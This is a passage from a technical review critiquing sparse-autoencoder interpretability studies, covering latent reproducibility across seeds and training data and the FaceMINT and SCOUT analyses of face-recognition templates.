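Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs repeatedly on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still received high automatic readability scores. Reproducibility is therefore a valuable extra check because it can reveal failures that readability scores don't show, though the experiment covered only one language model.

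### How much data a reproducible latent needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million, again using language models and the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 41.1% and then 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller training sets, so it was a poor indicator of whether the individual latents matched.

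These figures may overstate the agreement for the smaller SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This is extremely unlikely to happen by chance unless both runs started from the same initial weights, in which case some of the agreement comes from the starting point. However, 100% overlap is not a realistic target, since Paulo and Belrose found much lower overlap even between SAEs trained on the same data.

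The 17 million embeddings from a large face dataset fall between the two smallest amounts of training data in this study. The comparison is rough, because face embeddings have fewer dimensions than Gemma's activations and researchers can train on the same photographs many times. But it means a good reconstruction of face templates does not guarantee that another sample of faces would produce the same latents.

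### Stability in vision models

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured seed dependence in image encoders. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, the stability of two dictionaries is

Stability = the highest possible average of dᵢ · d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎

where dᵢ is a vector in one dictionary, d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ is its partner in the other, and the maximum runs over all one-to-one pairings p. Identical dictionaries score 1, whatever their order. The formal definition also allows a vector to pair with the reverse of its partner, which can only raise the score.

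TopK SAEs trained on more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens had a stability of about 0.5 across four runs. Fel and colleagues saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data. In one example, the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another; the closest vector had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Two researchers who trained the same SAE could therefore give different accounts of why the model recognised a rabbit.

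Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a change of seed and half are new. An average similarity of 0.5 cannot establish this, because the average would be the same if every vector had turned by 60°. The distribution of individual similarities would distinguish the two cases. In language models, Paulo and Belrose found a cluster of close matches and a cluster of poor ones, which fits Fel and colleagues' interpretation.

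Older methods of building dictionaries, such as variants of non-negative matrix factorisation, were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Fel and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both with the Archetypal SAE. It requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of activation vectors from the data:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₙaₙ

The weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1, so each dictionary vector lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the activation vectors. An ordinary SAE can place a dictionary vector anywhere that helps the reconstruction, including far from any real activation. The constraint removes much of this freedom and can be added to TopK, JumpReLU and other SAE designs.

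The constraint makes the dictionary less flexible. An average of face activations resembles the activation of a face, so it would not normally equal a pure "smile" direction like the one Plesh and colleagues computed by subtraction. Centring the data can remove this obstacle. If every photograph shows either a smiling or a neutral face, and researchers first subtract the overall average, the average of the smiling faces points exactly in the "smile" direction. Fel and colleagues also introduce a relaxed version that lets dictionary vectors move slightly outside the hull. They report that it reconstructs activations as well as the best ordinary SAEs and is much more stable, and that it does better at recovering known classification directions and separating artificial mixtures of images.

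Those additional tests are important because stability alone is easy to achieve. An SAE whose dictionary vectors are frozen at the same random values in every run would have a perfect stability score of 1.

### Applying the controls to faces

All these experiments used language models or general-purpose image encoders. Face-recognition networks could behave differently because their inputs are so alike, with the eyes, nose and mouth aligned to nearly the same place in every crop. Even an untrained network might therefore give similar embeddings to faces with thick black glasses, and an SAE could learn an "eyeglasses" latent from that similarity. Researchers could test this by training one SAE on the embeddings of a trained face network and another on those of an untrained copy, then comparing how well each SAE's latents match the CelebA labels. The difference would show how much of the match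 depends on learning to recognise people.

A frozen decoder would provide a baseline for both label matching and the error rates on rebuilt templates. Repeated training would matter most when someone cites a particular latent as the reason for a match. If two equally accurate SAEs link the same match to different features, an investigator needs to know that before relying on either explanation.

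## Inspecting the features of face-recognition models

Research on SAEs for face templates began at the University of Ljubljana in 2024, before most of these controls existed. In *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rot and Grm (2024) used the Gated design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues to turn templates into sparse codes. To interpret each latent, they looked at the photographs that activated it most strongly and, as a second check, generated pictures that maximise its activation. They concluded that methods developed for language models also work well on face recognition. Both researchers took part in MIXBAI, a project that the Slovenian Research and Innovation Agency funded partly to find out whether biometric systems treat people fairly. Plesh and colleagues' "smile" direction came from the same project.

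A larger, later study, *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2026), presented a software library for inspecting face-recognition models and tried it on AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer. The researchers computed a template of 512 numbers for every photograph in Glint360K, then trained standard, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the templates. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, or 128 for every number in the template. One training run took about two hours on a single graphics card, because the face network had to process each photograph only once.

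### What SwinFace had already learned

A network trained only on identity gets no labels for glasses, so an "eyeglasses" latent in its templates would mean that it learned to represent glasses without being taught to. In *SwinFace*, however, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained a network to recognise 85,742 celebrities, then continued training it on identity and 42 other tasks together: estimating age, recognising seven expressions and predicting the 40 yes-or-no labels in CelebA.

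Rot and colleagues list eight readable latents for SwinFace, and six of them are each close to one of these labels. "Eyeglasses" is itself a label. "Squinting" resembles the label "narrow eyes", "red cheeks" resembles "rosy cheeks", "large forehead" resembles "receding hairline", "dark hair" resembles "black hair", and "Arab headdress" resembles "wearing hat". The other two, obstructed mouths and nasolabial folds (the lines from the nose to the corners of the mouth), have no obvious counterpart.

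SwinFace's shared layers were trained on the labels. Although a separate branch computes the template from the last of those layers, the joint training seems to have changed the templates. On the difficult IJB-C test set, with the FMR fixed at one in 10,000, SwinFace had an FNMR of 3.3%, compared with 4.3% for the same kind of transformer trained on identity alone. Qin and colleagues credit the extra tasks for the improvement. Finding these concepts in SwinFace therefore provides little evidence about whether networks trained only on identity also contain them. Training an SAE on the earlier version of SwinFace, from before the extra tasks, could show which concepts were already there.

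AdaFace is better evidence because its training objective concerns only identity. In Rot and colleagues' list of readable latents, no concept appears under both AdaFace and SwinFace. The closest pair is baseball caps in AdaFace and Arab headdresses in SwinFace. The list therefore does not support their claim that the two networks share many concepts, which they take as a sign that networks trained for a similar purpose learn similar features.

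### Codes with more active latents than the template has numbers

Rot and colleagues tried 11 or 12 sparsity settings for each design and picked the one they considered best for each network. The table shows the results.

| SAE | SwinFace: active latents | ever active | error | AdaFace: active latents | ever active | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 206 | 64% | 0.0000 | 445 | 95% | 0.0000 |
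| Gated | 301 | 78% | 0.0000 | 342 | 96% | 0.0026 |
| TopK | 200 | 94% | 0.0000 | 400 | 99% | 0.0003 |
| JumpReLU | 245 | 15% | 0.0000 | 941 | 67% | 0.0001 |

The error is the mean squared error per number in the template. It was about 0.91 when the sparsity penalty was strong enough to set every latent to zero, and the largest error in the table is less than 0.3% of that. This largest error corresponds to an angle of about 3° between a template and its reconstruction, which could change a comparison score of 0.5 by at most about 0.05. Rot and colleagues do not report the FMR or FNMR of the reconstructed templates, but errors this small could change either rate only slightly.

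The number of active latents is more of a problem. The JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace uses 941 latents for each face, which is 1.4% of its dictionary but almost twice as many as the 512 numbers in the template. An SAE could reconstruct templates perfectly with 512 active latents, without learning anything about faces. It would need two latents for each number, with dictionary vectors pointing in opposite directions along that axis, like (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the toy dictionary. One latent of each pair would be active, and the code would be a copy of the template.

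The other SAEs use fewer than 512, but they could still be copying the templates if the templates vary along fewer than 512 directions. The TopK results are consistent with SwinFace's templates varying along about 200 directions and AdaFace's along about 400. SwinFace's error falls from 0.170 with 50 active latents to 0.061 with 100 and 0.000 with 200. AdaFace's error falls from 0.219 with 50 to 0.096 with 200, and gets close to zero only at 400.

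Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, could test this by showing how many components are needed to reach the same error. Rot and colleagues used PCA only to compare how often units are active. Each principal component and each number in the original template was active on about half of the photographs, which is unsurprising for quantities that are positive about as often as negative.

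The number of active latents is another sign of copying. In a later test, the JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace averaged 942 active latents for each of three groups: older men with beards, people in baseball caps, and people with a bindi, a dot worn on the forehead. The standard deviation within each group was at most 1. If latents switched on rarely and independently, with about 940 active on average, the standard deviation would be about 31, the square root of 940. JumpReLU does not fix the number of active latents, so most of them probably either fire on nearly every face or form opposite pairs like those described above.

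Rot and colleagues also had a better JumpReLU setting for AdaFace. With a penalty ten times weaker, the SAE had 660 active latents and an error that rounds to zero. Seven of the eight readable latents they list for AdaFace come from the denser SAE.

### Which latents the examiners looked at

Rot and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE, all from those that fire on between one photograph in 100,000 and one in 1,000. For each latent, two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly. They called the latent interpretable if they agreed on what most of those photographs had in common.

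The choice of band leaves out most of the latents active on a face. The average number of active latents per face equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. About 43,600 latents ever fired in the JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace. Even if every one of them fired at the top of the band, on one photograph in 1,000, they would account for only 44 of the 941 latents active on an average face. At least 95% of the active latents must therefore fire more often than those in the sample. Rot and colleagues also looked at some of the most common latents, which fire on more than 10% of photographs, and found no pattern in the overwhelming majority.

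At the other end of the scale, they rejected latents for single people as memorisation of the dataset. Glint360K has about 47 photographs per person, and the bottom of the band corresponds to 170, so most of these latents would fall below it. In the Gated SAEs, a large group of latents fires on only 10 to 100 photographs each, about the number expected for a detector of one person. Such latents would not help explain a comparison between two strangers, but they could be a large part of what an SAE learns from a network trained to tell people apart.

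The table lists the 16 readable latents, with results from the tests described below. A dash means the concept is missing from the published survey results.

| Name given to the latent | Network and SAE | Survey agreement | Clear generated picture | People in the top 256 photographs | Most photographs of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 97.7% | yes | 122 | 8 |
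| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 98.9% | yes | 132 | 16 |
| Overweight | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 59.6% | no | 87 | 31 |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 97.7% | yes | 65 | 77 |
| Baseball caps | AdaFace, JumpReLU | – | no | 108 | 61 |
| Young male Asians | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 95.5% | yes | 50 | 47 |
| Bindi | AdaFace, JumpReLU | 88.8% | yes | 41 | 92 |
| Bald white men | AdaFace, TopK | 97.7% | yes | 246 | 3 |
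| Squinting | SwinFace, JumpReLU | 24.7% | yes | 170 | 8 |
| Eyeglasses | SwinFace, Gated | – | no | 128 | 26 |
| Dark hair, background | SwinFace, Gated | – | no | 71 | 106 |
| Arab headdress | SwinFace, Gated | – | no | 165 | 15 |
| Nasolabial folds | SwinFace, Gated | – | no | 225 | 7 |
| Large forehead | SwinFace, Gated | 16.9% | no | 233 | 5 |
| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace, Gated | 95.5% | no | 234 | 4 |
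| Red cheeks | SwinFace, TopK | 19.1% | yes | 230 | 6 |

Rot and colleagues say that relatively few latents had an apparent meaning, but they don't say how many. A sample of 200 latents from each of the eight SAEs makes 1,600 in total. The 16 in the table are only examples, so the share with an apparent meaning could be 1% or many times that.

They describe even this as an improvement on the original template, where they say none of the 512 numbers has a meaning. They base that claim on theory about how networks store features, and they don't report having the same examiners inspect those numbers. Such an inspection would also be a weak comparison, because the axes of a face template are arbitrary. It would be better to show the examiners the photographs that lie furthest along principal components or random directions. The study has no controls with random weights either.

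Several of the names combine properties that could vary separately, such as age, sex and a beard. This looks like composition, the merging of independent properties into one latent. A latent for bearded older men would be less useful for explaining a match than separate latents for beards and age, because an investigator could not tell whether the beard or the age mattered.

### What 89 people saw in the photographs

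Rot and colleagues then asked 89 people to describe in their own words what the photographs for each latent had in common. This is a stricter test than offering a list of options, because participants can't reach an answer such as "bindi" by elimination. The researchers recruited the participants through their own research groups and social circles, and nine of the participants were experts in biometrics.

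At least 88.8% of participants agreed with the researchers' interpretation for seven of the 11 concepts, and 59.6% agreed on "overweight". Fewer than 25% agreed on the remaining three. Of the 89 participants, 15 saw large foreheads, 17 saw red cheeks and 22 saw squinting. All three are SwinFace latents, and two examiners had agreed on each. Agreement between two people who have looked at hundreds of such grids evidently doesn't reliably predict what others will see.

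The researchers themselves decided which answers counted as agreement, sometimes generously. They accepted "elliptical head shape" for "large forehead", and "they all look very young" for "infants". For "bald white men", they accepted answers such as "baldness" and "they are all bald", so the 97.7% is evidence for "bald" more than for "white" or "men". They also say that agreement was above chance for every concept, but an open-ended question has no clear chance level.

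### Classifiers and generated pictures

Rot and colleagues also used face classifiers to check the latents' names, comparing the 256 photographs that activated each latent most with the 256 that activated it least. For "infants", an age classifier put 239 of the top photographs in the 0–2 age group and the other 17 in the 3–9 group. It put none of the least-activating photographs in the 0–2 group. For "young male Asians", a second classifier labelled 250 of the top photographs as Asian and 244 as male, compared with 48 and 145 of the least-activating ones.

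It labelled 172 of the top photographs for "bald white men" as white, but the remaining third do not fit the name.

For properties without a ready-made classifier, the researchers used CLIP to compare each photograph with phrases such as "a cartoon drawing of a face". This separated the two sets almost completely for "overweight" and less cleanly for "baseball caps". In the published plot for "caricatures, comics", nearly all the top pictures have a probability below 0.2 of being drawings. The grid shows only drawings, so the plot's axis is probably reversed.

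These checks measure precision among the strongest activations, but not recall. A sparse latent is zero on nearly every photograph, so the 256 photographs with the lowest activations are an arbitrary choice among millions tied at zero. Testing whether the "infants" latent detects infants in general would require collecting photographs of infants and counting how many activate it.

The generated pictures are a more independent kind of evidence. The method, called activation maximisation, starts from noise and changes the input picture I to increase

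aᵢ(I) − R(I)

where aᵢ is the latent's activation and R is a penalty on unnatural pictures. Changing the pixels directly tends to give noisy results. Rot and colleagues got the clearest faces with a technique called Deep Image Prior, in which an untrained network draws the picture and the optimiser adjusts that network's weights. The untrained network favours smooth, natural-looking shapes but has never seen a face. If the result has a beard, the beard must come from the face-recognition network and the latent.

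The method failed to produce a coherent picture for about 20% of AdaFace's latents and 75% of SwinFace's. Rot and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are easier to work with because their structure suits pictures. The SAE design may also matter. All six Gated latents in the table came from SwinFace, and the method failed on all of them. It worked on both SwinFace latents from other designs and on six of AdaFace's eight latents. Generating pictures for the Gated SAE on AdaFace would help to separate the effect of the SAE design from that of the network.

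The survey also tested the generated pictures. Among participants who had already named the concept, everyone agreed that the pictures for "infants" and "caricatures" showed it, but only 47% agreed for "bindi". Because these participants already knew what they were supposed to see, showing the generated picture alone and asking what it depicts would have been a fairer test.

### The same people in one grid

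The top photographs for a latent can look alike because they share a property, or because they show the same people. Rot and colleagues rejected latents that respond to a single person, but not those that respond mostly to a few. Of the top 256 photographs for "dark hair, background", 106 show the same person. For "bindi", 92 show the same person, and the set contains only 41 people. If one of those 41 has a distinctive face and usually wears a bindi, the latent might respond partly to her face.

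The top sets contain 144 people on average, and the least-activating sets contain 196. Rot and colleagues conclude that the readable latents are slightly more focused on identity than a random sample, but "not significantly so". They report no significance test, and their figures are evidence against this conclusion.

There are 16 sets of each kind. The published standard deviations are 69.8 and 15.5, or 72.1 and 16.0 after the usual correction for estimating them from 16 values. The standard error of the difference is

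√(72.1²/16 + 16.0²/16) ≈ 18.5

The difference of 52 people is 2.8 times as large. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of set were equally varied.

The comparison may understate the problem, because the least-activating sets do not look like random samples. Glint360K contains so many people that 256 photographs drawn at random should nearly all show different people, but the sets average 196 people, and one has 25 photographs of the same person. The software may have picked among the millions of ties in the order the dataset stores its photographs, with each person's pictures together.

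The averages also obscure a difference between the SAEs. The image sets for the seven JumpReLU latents for AdaFace contain an average of 86 people, compared with 182 for the eight SwinFace latents. Most of the names that survey participants agreed on are for the AdaFace latents, so part of that agreement could come from seeing the same faces repeatedly. Repetition cannot explain all of it, because participants also easily recognised "bald white men" and "mouth obstructed", whose sets contain 246 and 234 people.

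Rot and colleagues looked for other confounds and found none. They report no significant difference in how far the faces are turned to the side, but the spread of angles is 17° in the top set for "bald white men" and 28° in the comparison set. That is a much larger gap than chance would explain with 256 largely unrelated photographs in each set. They also saw no pattern in the backgrounds, although one of their latents is called "dark hair, background".

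### Removing the beard, the cap or the glasses

A latent that responds to a beard, and not to the man wearing it, should stop activating when the beard is edited out of his photograph. Rot and colleagues tested this for five latents by removing beards, caps, glasses and bindis from photographs and giving bald men hair. They used 62 pairs of photographs for "bindi" and 16 for each of the others. The table gives their averages. The last column is calculated from the published template lengths and similarities.

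| Latent | Activation before | after | Active latents before | after | Template similarity | Distance the template moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | 1.67 | 0.00 | 942 | 940 | 0.73 | 16.2 |
| Bald white men | 0.47 | 0.02 | 199 | 199 | 0.75 | 14.6 |
| Baseball caps | 1.52 | 0.00 | 942 | 941 | 0.68 | 15.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 302 | 300 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 942 | 941 | 0.58 | 22.6 |

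The mean activation across the five latents fell from 1.12 to 0.08. This is the best evidence in the study, because the person stays the same while the property changes. It addresses much of the concern about repeated faces, although the "bindi" latent kept almost a quarter of its activation and may also respond to something else. It also shows that the latent for older men with beards depends on the beard. Testing whether it also depends on age would require editing the photographs to make the men look younger.

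The researchers draw a second conclusion that the data do not support. Because the number of active latents typically fell by only one, they infer that the edit switched off the latent in question and left the others active. But a count does not show *which* latents are active. If a code changes from (0.9, 0.4, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0.8), two latents are active both times, yet every value is different. In the TopK SAE, which produced "bald white men", the count cannot change at all because k fixes it. (Its value of 199 also suggests an SAE with k = 200, not the one with k = 400 that the researchers list as their best for AdaFace.)

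The templates themselves moved a long way. For "older men, beards", they had a length of 21.8 before the edit and 22.3 after it, with a cosine similarity of 0.73. The squared distance between two such vectors is

21.8² + 22.3² − 2 × 21.8 × 22.3 × 0.73 ≈ 263

so the template moved by about 16.2. The latent changed by 1.67. If its dictionary vector has length 1, switching it off accounts for a movement of 1.67, about a tenth of the total distance. The SAE reconstructs both templates almost perfectly, so changes in other latents must account for the rest.

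Rot and colleagues do not state how long the dictionary vectors are, but at least one of their SAEs cannot have used length 1. A standard SAE for AdaFace had to add vectors about 22 long to its offset, and its latent activations summed to only 9.1. A sum of unit-length vectors cannot be longer than the sum of their weights. But for the beard latent to explain the whole movement, its dictionary vector would have to be nearly 10 long. That would be odd for a latent whose activation is slightly below the average of 1.95 for active latents in that SAE. The researchers could settle this by subtracting the two codes for each pair of photographs and reporting which latents changed and by how much.

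Some of the template's movement may come from the editing itself. Removing a bindi changes a small part of the picture but moved the template further than removing a beard or a cap did. Either AdaFace relies heavily on the bindi or the edits altered other parts of the face. Repainting the same patch of forehead without removing the bindi would show how much of the movement is an artefact. The study also does not check that unrelated edits leave a latent unchanged, for example that the beard latent still fires after a bearded man's glasses are removed.

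The average similarities all stay above the thresholds at which the two networks accept a match, 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace. Rot and colleagues present this as evidence that the edits preserved identity. It also means that the networks would usually still match the edited photograph to the same person, so none of these properties was decisive for the match.

The researchers call this experiment a feature ablation study, but they changed the photographs and observed the latents. The experiment therefore shows what activates a latent, but not how the latent affects a comparison score. Measuring that effect requires changing the latent while keeping the photograph the same. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) examines editing the templates themselves.

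## Editing face templates through single features

Rot and colleagues changed photographs and recorded how a latent responded. In SCOUT, Todorov and colleagues do the reverse. They add one latent's dictionary vector to a finished template, generate a face image from the result, and check whether the face has gained the property the latent seems to represent. Four of the SCOUT researchers also worked on FaceMINT. The biometrics conference IJCB accepted the SCOUT paper, according to University of Ljubljana's *July 2026* (2026).

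The researchers trained one SAE for each of four face-recognition networks: a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained with AdaFace's loss, a larger convolutional network trained with ArcFace's, and a Swin transformer trained with CosFace's. They describe all four networks as trained only to tell people apart, so a latent for eyeglasses would mean more here than in SwinFace, which was also trained on attribute labels. The Swin transformer may be an exception. In a table comparing the two studies, Todorov and colleagues list the SwinFace results from FaceMINT under the same network name, so this network could be SwinFace itself.

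Each SAE uses the BatchTopK design and has 8,192 latents, or 16 for every number in the template. An average of 32 latents are active per face. Training on the Glint360K templates took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and every latent fired at least once. The FaceMINT SAEs used at least 200 latents per face and may mostly have been copying the template. Copying is unlikely with only 32 latents, but the resulting code is also much less accurate.

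### What 32 latents leave out

Todorov and colleagues call their reconstruction error low, at 0.0006 to 0.0008, and define it as the average squared distance between a template and its reconstruction. They also report a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 between the two. These figures cannot both be right, because the templates have length 1, and a squared distance of 0.0008 would then mean a cosine similarity of at least 0.9996.

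The figures agree if the reported error is an average over the template's 512 numbers. Multiplying it by 512 gives the total squared error. As in the worked example in the first section, that total should equal one minus the squared cosine if the reconstruction has the length that minimizes the error for its direction.

| Network | Reported error | Error × 512 | Cosine | 1 − cosine² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
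| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.0008 | 0.41 | 0.774 | 0.40 |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.0007 | 0.36 | 0.810 | 0.34 |
| ArcFace | 0.0008 | 0.41 | 0.769 | 0.41 |
| CosFace, Swin | 0.0006 | 0.31 | 0.828 | 0.31 |

The SAEs therefore lose between 31% and 41% of a template's squared length. FaceMINT's older TopK SAE loses about 0.04% on AdaFace, roughly a thousand times less. The researchers list its error as 0.0003, which looks only slightly better than the other SAEs' errors because it doesn't account for template length. The AdaFace templates in that study are about 20 long, so the loss is about 0.15 out of a squared length of 400.

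A loss of 40% could greatly affect matching. If the cosine between a template and its reconstruction is 0.774, instead of the 0.96 assumed in the first section, reconstructing one of two templates could move their score from 0.5 to anywhere between −0.16 and 0.94. The score would fall to 0.39 if the error were unrelated to the other template. Todorov and colleagues do not report the FMR or FNMR of reconstructed templates, so it is unknown how well the 32 latents alone would distinguish people.

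They say they use the SAE mainly as a dictionary of features, not as a faithful copy of the template. Their edits start from the original template, so the missing part does not damage them. It does limit what the latents can explain about a match. For two templates x and y of length 1, the score splits exactly into

x · y = b · y + z₁(d₁ · y) + … + zₘ(dₘ · y) + (x − x̂) · y

An investigator could use these terms to rank the latents by how much each adds to a particular score. However, the last term comes from the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and can't be assigned to any latent. Since this error has a length of about 0.56 to 0.64 here, the last term alone could in principle account for a score of 0.5.

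### From a phrase to a latent

FaceMINT's examiners looked at latents and tried to name them. SCOUT starts with the name. For "bald", Todorov and colleagues wrote three positive prompts ("bald person", "hairless head", "visible scalp") and three negative ones ("thick hair", "voluminous hair", "hair parting"). CLIP compares each photograph with the prompts and gives it a score for baldness. The 1,024 photographs with the highest scores form a positive set, and the 1,024 with the lowest form a negative set. The selectivity of latent n for concept c is

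Sₙ(c) = (share of the positive set on which n fires) − (share of the negative set on which n fires)

If a latent fires on 700 of the baldest faces and 20 of the least bald, its selectivity is 0.684 − 0.020 = 0.664. The ten most selective latents go on to a second test, called concept agreement:

Aₙ(c) = share of the photographs in Tₙ whose score for c is above 0.5

Here Tₙ contains the 10,000 photographs that activate the latent most strongly, with repeated people removed. The researchers keep a latent only if its agreement is at least 80%.

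The second test, agreement, is necessary because a latent for men could have high selectivity for "bald". It would fire on most bald faces and on few faces with voluminous hair, many of which belong to women. But most of its top-activating photographs would show men with hair, so it would fail the agreement test. Removing repeated people is also a clear improvement on FaceMINT.

The table lists the latents for which the researchers give both figures.

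| Concept | Network | Selectivity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| bald | AdaFace, convolutional | 0.719 | 99.9% |
| bald | AdaFace, transformer | 0.794 | 100.0% |
| bald | ArcFace | 0.572 | 99.9% |
| bald | CosFace, Swin | 0.593 | 92.3% |
| long red hair | CosFace, Swin | 0.593 | 84.1% |
| singing | AdaFace, transformer | 0.514 | 89.9% |
| forehead dot | AdaFace, convolutional | 0.502 | 82.5% |
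| animated faces | ArcFace | 0.768 | 80.7% |
| overweight | ArcFace | 0.554 | 89.5% |
| gray beard | ArcFace | 0.468 | 80.0% |
| sunglasses | ArcFace | 0.356 | 89.5% |
| smiling | ArcFace | 0.249 | 83.9% |

A latent can pass both tests and still respond to a narrower group of faces than its name suggests. FaceMINT's latent for "bald white men" would have near-perfect agreement with "bald", because everyone in its top photographs is bald. It would miss other bald people, which would lower its selectivity, but the procedure sets no minimum for selectivity. The "smiling" latent has a selectivity of 0.249. If it rarely fires on the negative set, it misses about three quarters of the faces that CLIP scores highest for smiling.

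The 80% cut-off is also easier to reach by chance for some concepts than for others, because agreement isn't adjusted for how common a property is. If CLIP scored half the photographs in Glint360K above 0.5 for "smiling", a latent unrelated to smiles would reach 50%. For a forehead dot, an unrelated latent would score close to zero, so 82.5% is much stronger evidence. Subtracting the average agreement of random latents would make the figures comparable.

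"Forehead dot" resembles the "bindi" latent in FaceMINT. Both seem to come from the same AdaFace network, through SAEs of different designs, which suggests that the templates themselves contain a direction for the property. However, the two studies share most of their researchers, so this isn't an independent rediscovery, and they may have chosen the phrase because they knew about the earlier latent.

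Todorov and colleagues do not report what share of all latents they matched to a concept. Of the 32,768 latents in the four SAEs, the table lists 12, and the comparison with image editors described below adds about 11 if it uses one latent per concept and network. They also do not say how many phrases they tried without finding a latent. Searching several thousand phrases and counting the latents that pass would give an estimate of that share, and this would be practical because the whole procedure takes under five minutes per phrase. They describe the associations between latents and concepts as stable, but they report no SAEs retrained from another seed, so "stable" here does not mean reproducible in the sense used by Paulo and Belrose.

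### Adding the feature and drawing the face

To edit a template x, Todorov and colleagues scale the latent's dictionary vector to length 1, call it d, and compute

x′ = (x + a·d) / ‖x + a·d‖

The number a sets the strength of the edit, and the division returns the template to length 1. The edit uses only the latent's dictionary vector; the encoder determined when the latent fired, and so which latent the search selected. A successful edit therefore shows that the dictionary vector carries the same property the latent responds to, which FaceMINT did not test.

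The researchers need a decoder to turn templates into face images that show what an edit changed. They mostly use Deep Face Decoder, which predicts a face directly from a template and needs about a day of training for each recognition network. CLIP then scores the decoded face. The attribute gain is this score minus the score for the face decoded from the unedited template. Plesh and colleagues had already used Deep Face Decoder to view nearly the same kind of edit along directions found without an SAE.

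The table shows the gain for "bald", averaged over 100 templates from LFW. The last column gives the gain for the face the researchers chose as an illustration.

| Network | Average gain, a = 0.2 | Average gain, a = 0.4 | Illustrated face, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.200 | 0.527 | 0.585 |
| ArcFace | 0.197 | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.107 | 0.487 | 0.754 |
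| CosFace, Swin | 0.042 | 0.283 | 0.734 |

Average baldness rises in all four networks, which an arbitrary direction seems unlikely to cause. This is good evidence that these dictionary vectors carry information about baldness. However, the illustrated face showed a larger gain than average in every network, and more than twice the average in the Swin transformer.

The edits are also large compared with what a latent normally adds to a template. If the 32 active latents contribute about equally and their dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular, each adds a vector of length about 0.14, roughly a third the size of an edit with a = 0.4. A latent may add much more on the faces it fits best, so publishing the range of natural activations would show whether such an edit stays within it.

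Todorov and colleagues measure only the property they intend to add. If the "bald" latent resembles FaceMINT's "bald white men", adding it to a woman's template might produce a bald woman or a bald man, and both pictures would have a high gain. Scoring the decoded faces for age, sex and skin colour as well would distinguish these cases. The researchers also do not test removal, since they do not assume that a negative value of *a* produces the opposite property.

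### Two decoders and one scoring model

A decoder's own tendencies affect the faces it reconstructs. Dai, Shen and colleagues, who developed the template-inversion method CLIP-FTI, report that faces reconstructed from templates tend to have over-smoothed eyes, noses and mouths. A decoder might also add details that the template does not contain, such as wrinkles on any face with a gray beard.

To check for such effects, Todorov and colleagues decoded edits of ArcFace templates a second time with Arc2Face, a diffusion model trained separately from their main decoder. They tested "smiling", "overweight", "gray beard" and "sunglasses". The average gain rose with both decoders for all four concepts, but its size varied. On one example face, the "smiling" edit at a = 0.2 gave a gain of 0.32 with one decoder and 0.94 with the other. Because the size of a gain depends on the decoder as well as the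 template, it is risky to compare gains between networks that need different decoders.

Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, also decoded edited face templates with two models and found that most, but not all, effects agreed. With Arc2Face, moving a template either way along one direction made the face look younger. When two decoders agree, the effect is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Agreement does less to rule out a correlation that both could have learned from photographs, such as the one between gray beards and age.

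The scoring has a similar weakness, because the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14, scores the images both when selecting a latent and when evaluating its edit. The researchers did use different prompts for the two steps. For evaluation, they wrote five new positive and five new negative prompts and averaged the results over all 100 ways of choosing three of each, which shows that the gain does not depend on the exact wording. But if CLIP gave high "overweight" scores to faces photographed from close up, the search could select a latent for close-ups, the edit could make the decoded face fill more of the picture, and the score would rise even with the new prompts. Human raters or a classifier trained on CelebA's labels would provide a more independent check.

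### Comparison with editing the picture

The usual way to change a property in a template is to edit the photograph and compute a new template from it. Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with two image editors: StyleCLIP, which uses CLIP to steer an image generator, and W+ Adapter, which connects such a generator to a diffusion model. They used 100 celebrity photographs for each of four concepts and pooled the results from all four recognition networks. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the largest gain they report for a method, followed by the edited template's similarity to the original at that gain.

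| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| bald | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| smiling | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.47 |
| eyeglasses | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.96 / 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.46 |

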